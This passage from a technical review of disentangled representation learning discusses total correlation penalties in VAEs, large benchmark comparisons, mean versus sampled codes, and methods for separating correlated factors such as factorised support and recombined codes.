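For each network size, Chen, Xiang and Wang recorded which group size gave the best ELBO. The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the negative of the ordinary VAE loss, so a higher value means a better generative model. On every data set, the best group size first fell and then rose as the networks grew. The researchers attribute the fall to small networks being unable to fit a complete feature into one component, and the later rise to features becoming too complex for a single Gaussian component. The best group size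 also increased with β.

The effect of β may have a simpler cause. The ELBO weights total correlation by 1. At β = 10, β-TCVAE weights it by 10, while the grouped loss weights the part inside groups by 0, which is much closer to 1. Larger groups could therefore improve the ELBO merely by removing an excessive penalty. At β = 2 the weights are 2 and 0, equally far from 1, so this advantage disappears. Repeating the comparison with a weight of 1 inside the groups would test this explanation.

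The separation scores do not depend on this argument. With eight pairs of components, the grouped model had a higher average MIG than β-TCVAE with either 8 single components or 16, the same total number as in the grouped model, though its scores varied more. The result fits the view that total correlation should be low between factors and unrestricted within them. However, the user has to choose the group size, and all groups have the same size even when some factors need one component and others need two.

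### Image encoders and simulations in 2026

Work on independent codes has since spread beyond autoencoders. Kuang and colleagues, for example, train image networks that do not reconstruct the input. Their loss projects the codes onto random directions and matches each projection to the same projection of a target distribution with independent components. If every projection matched, the two distributions would be identical and the total correlation would be zero. Like the adversarial autoencoder, their method penalises the distance from the code distribution to a factorised target but not the information the codes carry about the input.

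The networks were tested on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, by training a linear classifier on their codes. The encoder's output passes through a further small network to become the penalised code. With the classifier trained on the encoder's output, accuracy was between 84.7% and 85.1% for moderately sparse targets, compared with 84.2% for VICReg, a method that penalises only covariance. On the penalised code itself, accuracy reached 80.8% in the best setting, compared with 78.9% for VICReg, but fell to 71.9% in a very sparse setting with about 1% of entries non-zero. Pressure towards independence is therefore compatible with good accuracy on ordinary photographs, at least at moderate sparsity.

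Kuang and colleagues' networks had less dependence between pairs of components, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion, than networks trained with VICReg. So did networks trained by contrastive learning, which rewards a network for distinguishing two views of the same image from views of different images and has no explicit target for independence. A method can therefore produce low dependence without explicitly targeting it. The experiment also doesn't vary the weight on dependence alone or compare components with known factors, so it cannot show whether independence caused the higher accuracy or made the components more meaningful.

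*Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* uses a total-correlation VAE to compress simulated flows past two cylinders, one behind the other. It sets a large weight on total correlation and zero weight on the input information, to preserve reconstruction quality. A second network generates new codes for a chosen distance between the cylinders, and a team of language-model agents analyses the decoded flows. The agents found, for example, that the point with the greatest loss of momentum stays about 1.2 cylinder diameters ahead of a position level with the second cylinder's centre, with an R² of 0.997.

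This result tests the whole chain of models, and an ordinary VAE might have worked as well. The paper's stated reason for the penalty is to make each component capture an independent factor from the parameter space, but these simulations have only one parameter, the distance. Much of the remaining variation is the movement of the wake over time. Where vortices form at regular intervals, the flow repeats, and a smooth code for it traces a loop. As with rotation, the components that describe the loop are dependent, so a large penalty could make the code less accurate.

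None of these experiments measured total correlation in a language model, where the codes are far larger. Researchers often study such models with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given word. If there are 16,000 features and each shares 0.01 nats of information with the ones before it, the total correlation is 160 nats by the chain rule. A method whose only access to the product of the marginals is a billion shuffled codes cannot certify more than ln 10⁹, or 20.7 nats, with high confidence. Measuring small groups of features would be practical, but it would miss any dependence that involves features outside the group.

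## Large comparisons and data with correlated factors

Most of the experiments so far come from papers that proposed one of the methods they tested. Locatello and colleagues instead implemented six existing methods: the β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which holds the bottleneck penalty near a target and raises the target during training. They ran each method on eight data sets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set random choices in training such as the initial weights, for a total of 14,400 models. They trained every model in the same way, with the same convolutional network, ten components and batches of 64.

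### Method, penalty strength and chance

The disentanglement scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues tried to predict the scores from the training settings. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance on average. Adding the penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than a run with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

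They conclude that seed and strength matter more than the method. This is true of the two combined, but the method alone explained more of the variance than strength added. These shares are averages, and they vary widely between data sets. For the mutual information gap (MIG), the method explained 72% of the variance on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, but only 27% on dSprites. Method and strength together explained 71% on dSprites.

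The study has some limits as a test of total correlation penalties. The β-TCVAE ran with batches of 64 instead of the original 2,048, although Chen and colleagues had found that smaller batches also worked. Each method used the same six strengths on every data set, and might have done better with other values. As in the earlier experiments, all the data sets had independent factors, which favours these methods.

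The scores sometimes rank models differently. Locatello and colleagues show two models of 3D Shapes whose components look about equally well separated when one varies them. One model has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, while the other has a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI score of 0.94. The MIG falls when several components record the same factor, whereas the DCI score falls when one component records several factors.

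### Choosing a model without labels

Someone who trains 50 models on unlabelled data has to pick one. Locatello and colleagues tested whether any quantity that needs no labels could guide the choice, including the reconstruction error, the bottleneck penalty, the full VAE loss and the estimated total correlation of the sampled code. None had a consistent rank correlation with the disentanglement scores. Chen and colleagues had plotted total correlation against the MIG, but they averaged over seeds, which left open whether low total correlation could identify the good runs. The results from Locatello and colleagues show that it can't do so reliably.

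They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a labelled data set and reusing them on other data sets. The table shows how often, with a new seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones. If choosing settings this way didn't help, the figure would be about 50%.

| Score used for choosing | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the final score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
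| Different from the final score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Good settings transferred well between dSprites and a version with coloured shapes, but not between less similar data sets. Even if settings transferred perfectly, the seed would still have to be chosen at random.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether separated codes help with later tasks. They predicted the factors from the mean code, using logistic regression or decision trees trained on 10 to 10,000 examples. Models with higher disentanglement scores tended to give more accurate predictions on the dSprites variants, but the relationship was weak or absent on other data sets, such as Cars3D. Some scores may also partly measure how much information the code carries. They found no reliable evidence that a separated code needs fewer labelled examples, or that lower total correlation in the sampled code improves accuracy.

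The negative result is limited because few of the models separated the factors well and a classifier can often undo mixing by itself. Locatello and colleagues cite other studies in which separation helped with fairness and visual reasoning puzzles, where the task depends more directly on how the code arranges information.

### Total correlation in sampled and mean codes

For each model, Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images and used the Gaussian formula to estimate total correlation in both the sampled code and the mean code. As β increased in the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE, total correlation fell in the sampled code on every data set but rose substantially in the mean code. FactorVAE showed a milder rise in the mean code. High values are strong evidence of dependence, although the formula detects only linear dependence.

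The two codes can have very different total correlations because total correlation does not depend on the scale of a component. Independent noise adds to each component's variance but leaves the covariances unchanged, so it lowers their correlations. Suppose one component is active, with a mean of variance 0.9 and noise of variance 0.1. A second is almost unused, with a mean of variance 0.0001 and noise of variance 1. The two means have a correlation of 0.99. In the sampled code, the second component is almost entirely noise, so the correlation is about 0.009 and the total correlation is 0.00004 nats. In the mean code, the correlation is 0.99 and the total correlation is 1.96 nats.

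Raising β leaves more components nearly unused, which probably explains much of the rise. If so, excluding components whose penalty is close to zero should remove most of the rise.

The bottleneck penalty bounds the total correlation of the sampled code, but no positive penalty, however small, bounds that of the mean code. Suppose x is a standard Gaussian variable and both code components have mean 0.1x, with independent noise of variance 0.99. Each component then matches the standard Gaussian prior, and the total penalty is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The total correlation of the sampled code must be smaller than this. But the mean code is (0.1x, 0.1x), whose total correlation is infinite. Shrinking the signal further can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making this total correlation finite.

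Locatello and colleagues computed every disentanglement score from the mean code. A classifier trained on the mean code can amplify a faint signal that sampling noise would have hidden. A model can therefore meet its training target and still give its users strongly dependent components.

Penalising the mean code directly helps only in part. The first version of DIP-VAE does this, and the Gaussian total correlation of its mean code stayed low throughout. However, the average mutual information between pairs of components rose with the penalty strength, in both the mean and the sampled code. Locatello and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that every mean have a variance of 1. With ten components and about six factors, the spare components must still vary with the input, and they can do so as uncorrelated but dependent functions of factors that other components already encode.

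### Labels and agreement between runs

One way to address the selection problem is to use a few labels. Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, trained a population of β-TCVAEs in parallel, regularly replacing weak models with altered copies of strong ones. When they ranked the models by MIG on 1,000 labelled dSprites images, about 0.14% of the data set, the final models had higher MIG and DCI scores than models selected with the same labels only after training. They also did better than an earlier method that adds the labels to the loss, and their results varied less between runs. This is practical for anyone who can label 1,000 images, but the training is no longer unsupervised.

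In another reply, Duan and colleagues proposed unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), which needs no labels. UDR trains several models with the same settings but different seeds and compares their codes, ignoring the order and sign of the components. Its premise is that there is essentially one way to separate the factors but many ways to mix them, so separated codes should agree across seeds. Duan and colleagues found that this agreement correlated well with scores that use labels.

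Agreement between models is less reliable as a training target. When Estermann and colleagues used it to rank their population, the missing-factor problem recurred, and the models learned only the factors that change the image most. One model scored 0.899 on UDR but only 0.198 on MIG, because the ranking does not depend on how many components a model uses.

To remedy this, they learn the factors in stages. They keep only images for which the learned components barely change, train again on this subset to find new factors, and repeat. They then train one final model using the components found at each stage as labels. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, this gave higher average scores than earlier unsupervised methods. The procedure requires the remaining factors to vary when the learned ones are nearly fixed, but correlation between factors reduces that variation. Correlation also undermines the premise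 of UDR, because it can make every run converge to the same mixture of factors.

### Two correlated factors

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use body height and foot length as an example. The two are clearly separate properties, but tall people tend to have long feet. Let h and f be height and foot length, both standard Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.8. The faithful code (h, f) has a total correlation of

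−½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.511 nats.

Now take the scaled sum and difference instead:

z₁ = (h + f)/√3.6 and z₂ = (h − f)/√0.4.

z₁ and z₂ each have variance 1, and their covariance is proportional to Var(h) − Var(f), which is zero. They are also jointly Gaussian, so they are independent and their total correlation is zero. But each component mixes both factors. Raising z₁ by one unit raises height and foot length by 0.95 each, while raising z₂ by one unit raises height by 0.32 and lowers foot length by the same amount.

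The ordinary bottleneck penalty favours the same mixture. If the decoder must recover h and f with a total squared error of 0.2, the sum-and-difference code needs a penalty of 1.79 nats. The faithful code, with equal noise in both components, needs 2.16 nats, of which 0.35 nats is total correlation. The noise-based preference that Rolínek and colleagues found does not count against the mixture either, because the sum and the difference are perpendicular directions.

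More generally, if each factor is a function of its own component of the code, then the code's total correlation is at least that of the factors, because processing components separately cannot increase total correlation. The right target in this example is therefore 0.511 nats, but someone without labels cannot know this.

Träuble and colleagues prove that when the factors are dependent, a generative model with a factorised prior cannot reproduce the data distribution if each of its components follows one factor, because it would generate combinations of factors with the wrong frequencies. Under a smoothness condition, some mixed code can reproduce the distribution exactly. The separated code therefore fits the data worse than this mixed code, whereas the two fit equally well in the impossibility theorem for independent factors.

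### Training on correlated factors

In an early test with dependent factors, Chen and colleagues varied only the two head angles in their synthetic faces and sampled them in four ways: independent and uniform, independent but not uniform, dependent but uncorrelated, and correlated. Models were generally less likely to separate the angles when the sampling was uneven. Even so, the β-TCVAE had a higher MIG than the β-VAE in all four cases, usually with a large difference in the medians.

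The dependence was mild, however. The most common combination of angles was only four times as frequent as the rarest, so the angles can share at most 0.23 nats of information. Träuble and colleagues add that a single overall score can hide one mixed pair among many separated factors. That objection is weaker here because there were only two factors to average over.

Träuble and colleagues ran a much larger test with 4,260 models. They correlated one pair of factors at a time by making combinations of their values rarer the further they lay from a straight line. The width of the resulting band, σ, is a fraction of each factor's range, and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For 2,880 of the models, they used the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. They measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the code. The table gives the average for the correlated pair,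 with the median for the other pairs in brackets. Lower values mean better separation.

| Band width σ | 3D Shapes: size and viewing angle | dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.20 (0.16) |
| 0.4 | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.16) |
| 0.7 | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.15) |
| No correlation | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.11 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.15) |

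On 3D Shapes, even weak dependence between the two factors has a large effect. If the factors are treated as continuous, the mutual information between them is about 0.43 nats at σ = 0.2 and less than 0.1 nats at σ = 0.4. The effect is much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, perhaps partly because the factors in these datasets were harder to separate even without the correlation.

The mixed codes looked like the sum and difference in the example. In the model with the best DCI score on strongly correlated 3D Shapes data, one component changed size and angle together along the band, and another changed them across it. The model could still reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and the codes for these images extended the pattern of the training codes in a regular grid. The code contained information about both factors, but its individual components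 did not separate them.

As this suggests, a simple correction worked. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two mixed components to the two factors. With σ = 0.2, labels for 100 images reduced the score for the correlated pair from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it to 0.15. The method fails when the mixture involves more than two components or when a factor has no natural order, as with colour.

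Pairs of images that differ in a single factor were even more effective. During training, the method estimates which components the two images share and gives those components the same value in both. If height changes between the images but foot length doesn't, both the sum and the difference change, but only one component of the faithful code does. Models trained this way often had perfect DCI scores at every strength of correlation, even though the factors in the pairs were correlated too. As with the auxiliary variables in nonlinear ICA, a small amount of structure in the data makes it possible to recover the factors, which a penalty on total correlation can't do.

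### Requiring every combination to be possible

In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022), Roth and colleagues proposed replacing independence with *factorised support*. The support of a code is the set of values it can take, regardless of how often it takes them. The support is factorised if every combination of the components' possible values can occur. Simon and colleagues use the same requirement in their theory of dependent factors.

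Suppose two factors each range from 0 to 1 and every combination occurs, though some are rare. The faithful code fills a square. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a tilted square that leaves the corners of the surrounding box empty. The Hausdorff distance measures this gap as the largest distance from a point in the box to the nearest code that occurs. It is zero for the faithful code and 0.5 for the rotated one, however strong the correlation is. Roth and colleagues turn this distance into a penalty, computed for pairs of components.

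*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* reports that the penalty alone matched traditional methods. Adding it to existing methods raised disentanglement scores by more than 60% in relative terms across a range of correlation shifts. Later predictions on data with a different correlation also improved, especially when the change was severe.

Factorised support alone does not identify the factors. The curved maps in the impossibility theorem send a square to itself, so they leave the support unchanged. For the Gaussian height and foot length above, every combination is possible in both the faithful code and the sum-and-difference code, so the criterion cannot distinguish them. If the correlation is so strong that some combinations never occur, even the faithful code fails the criterion. Roth and colleagues' criterion therefore suits factors with clear limits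 and a correlation that makes some combinations rare but not impossible.

### Conditional independence and hidden correlations

When labels are available, one can require the parts of a code to be independent only among inputs with the same label. Suppose z₁ should encode what a person is doing and z₂ who the person is. If one user runs more than another, z₁ and z₂ must be dependent over the whole data set, but they can be independent among recordings labelled "running". Funke and colleagues showed in 2022 that conditions of this kind are enough in some linear cases.

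Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, point out that the labels may be too coarse. Among recordings labelled "walking", one user may usually stroll and another walk briskly. Making z₁ independent of the user within this label removes the difference between strolling and brisk walking. That difference is useful because a classifier has to distinguish brisk walking from running, and the two are similar.

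Their proof uses the same reasoning as the lower bound on total correlation. Suppose a group of recordings contains equal numbers of strolls and brisk walks, and one user accounts for 25% of the strolls and 75% of the brisk walks. Walking style and user then share 0.13 nats of information. If z₁ determines the style and z₂ determines the user, then z₁ and z₂ must share at least as much. Forcing z₁ and z₂ to be independent within the group therefore loses information about the style or the user.

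Hu and Chen therefore group the recordings into finer clusters and require independence within each cluster. Because the clusters come from the code, bad clusters can damage the code, which then leads to worse clusters. To limit this feedback, a second network learns how much weight to give each shuffled pair (z₁, z₂). In the example, the ideal weight is 0.5 for combinations half as common as independence would predict and 1.5 for those 1.5 times as common.

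They tested the method on seven data sets. In one, coloured MNIST digits, the task is to tell odd digits from even ones. Colour is correlated with the digits in training, and the correlation is reversed in the test set. The table gives the accuracy. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.2% |
| Overall independence | 56.9% |
| Independence given odd or even | 58.5% |
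| Factorised support | 66.5% |
| Independence within fixed clusters | 79.0% |
| Hu and Chen's full method | 85.2% |

Here the methods that enforce overall independence, or independence given coarse labels, did far worse than training with labels alone. But on UCI-HAR, a set of smartphone recordings of people's movements, enforcing overall independence raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.9%, and the full method reached 86.2%. Across all seven data sets, Hu and Chen report an average accuracy gain of 7.8% over the best competing method. The networks are supervised and each part of the code has many components, so the results concern separation between labelled properties, not between single components learned without labels.

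### Minimal and sufficient components

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, change the definition of a separated code instead. A component zⱼ is *minimal* for a factor yᵢ if it carries no information about the input beyond what yᵢ determines. It is *sufficient* if it carries everything the input reveals about yᵢ. They measure how close a component comes to these ideals with two ratios:

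minimality = I(zⱼ;yᵢ)/I(zⱼ;x) and sufficiency = I(zⱼ;yᵢ)/I(yᵢ;x).

For the whole code, they average the best minimality of each component and the best sufficiency for each factor. Neither ratio requires the factors to be independent.

If two fair bits, y₁ and y₂, agree 90% of the time, the faithful code (y₁, y₂) has a total correlation of 0.368 nats, and its average minimality and average sufficiency are both 1. An alternative code consists of y₁ and a bit that records whether y₁ and y₂ differ. These two components are independent, so the total correlation is zero. But the second component is also independent of each factor taken alone, so the average minimality is only 0.5. The average sufficiency is 0.77 because y₁ partly predicts y₂. The alternative code therefore does better on total correlation, but the faithful code, which most people would call separated, does better on both scores.

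Almudévar and Ortega compared their scores with older ones on hand-built codes with four factors. Only their scores reached the maximum for a separated code at every level of dependence. They then trained 36 encoders on each of three data sets and evaluated them on samples with various correlations. Sufficiency tracked how well a classifier could predict each factor from a single component. This link was about equally strong at every level of dependence, but for the other scores it weakened as dependence increased. Minimality tracked how well a component resists changes in factors other than its own.

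High scores are easier to reach when the factors are strongly dependent, because a component that mixes two nearly identical factors still carries mostly information about one of them. A score of 0.9 therefore means less on such data than on data with independent factors. The scores also require labels, and because they sort values into bins, they provide no gradient for training. Almudévar and Ortega suggest replacing the mutual informations with bounds that a network can optimise, much as the bottleneck penalty replaced I(x;z).

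### Training on recombined codes

Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, build on factorised support but test it on images. They encode two images, form a new code by taking each component from one image or the other at random, and decode it. FactorVAE also shuffles components between images but doesn't decode the result. Jung and colleagues train the encoder with two further terms. One uses a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images like those in the data set, to make the recombined image more realistic. The other requires the recombined image, when encoded again, to match the recombined code, so that the decoder can't produce a realistic image unrelated to the code.

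This could work because taking one component from each of two images always gives a possible image with the faithful code, even if a rare one. With the codes of the tilted square, it can give a point in an empty corner of the box, which corresponds to no real object.

On 3D Shapes, the method had an average DCI score of 0.837, compared with 0.611 for FactorVAE and 0.613 for the β-TCVAE. On MPI3D, the scores were 0.458, 0.240 and 0.237. Some of this advantage may come from a more powerful decoder and from components that are vectors instead of single numbers. DisDiff is a fairer comparison because it uses the same encoder and decoder designs, but with a penalty based on mutual information. It scored 0.723 on 3D Shapes and 0.337 on MPI3D. In a separate test on 3D Shapes, both new terms raised the DCI score, which was 0.175 with neither term, 0.224 with the realism term alone, 0.597 with the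 consistency term alone and 0.887 with both.

The rule for recombining codes also has to suit the data. To separate objects in a scene, Jung and colleagues allow any component of one image to replace any component of the other, because a scene can contain any set of objects. Applying this rule to the attributes in 3D Shapes reduced the DCI score from 0.887 to 0.127.

These tests used the standard data sets, in which the factors are independent, so they do not show how well the method handles correlation. The diffusion model could be a weak point, because it learns from the same images as the encoder. If tall people with small feet are rare in the training data, the model will assign them a low probability, and the realism term will push the recombined images back towards the correlation between height and foot size.
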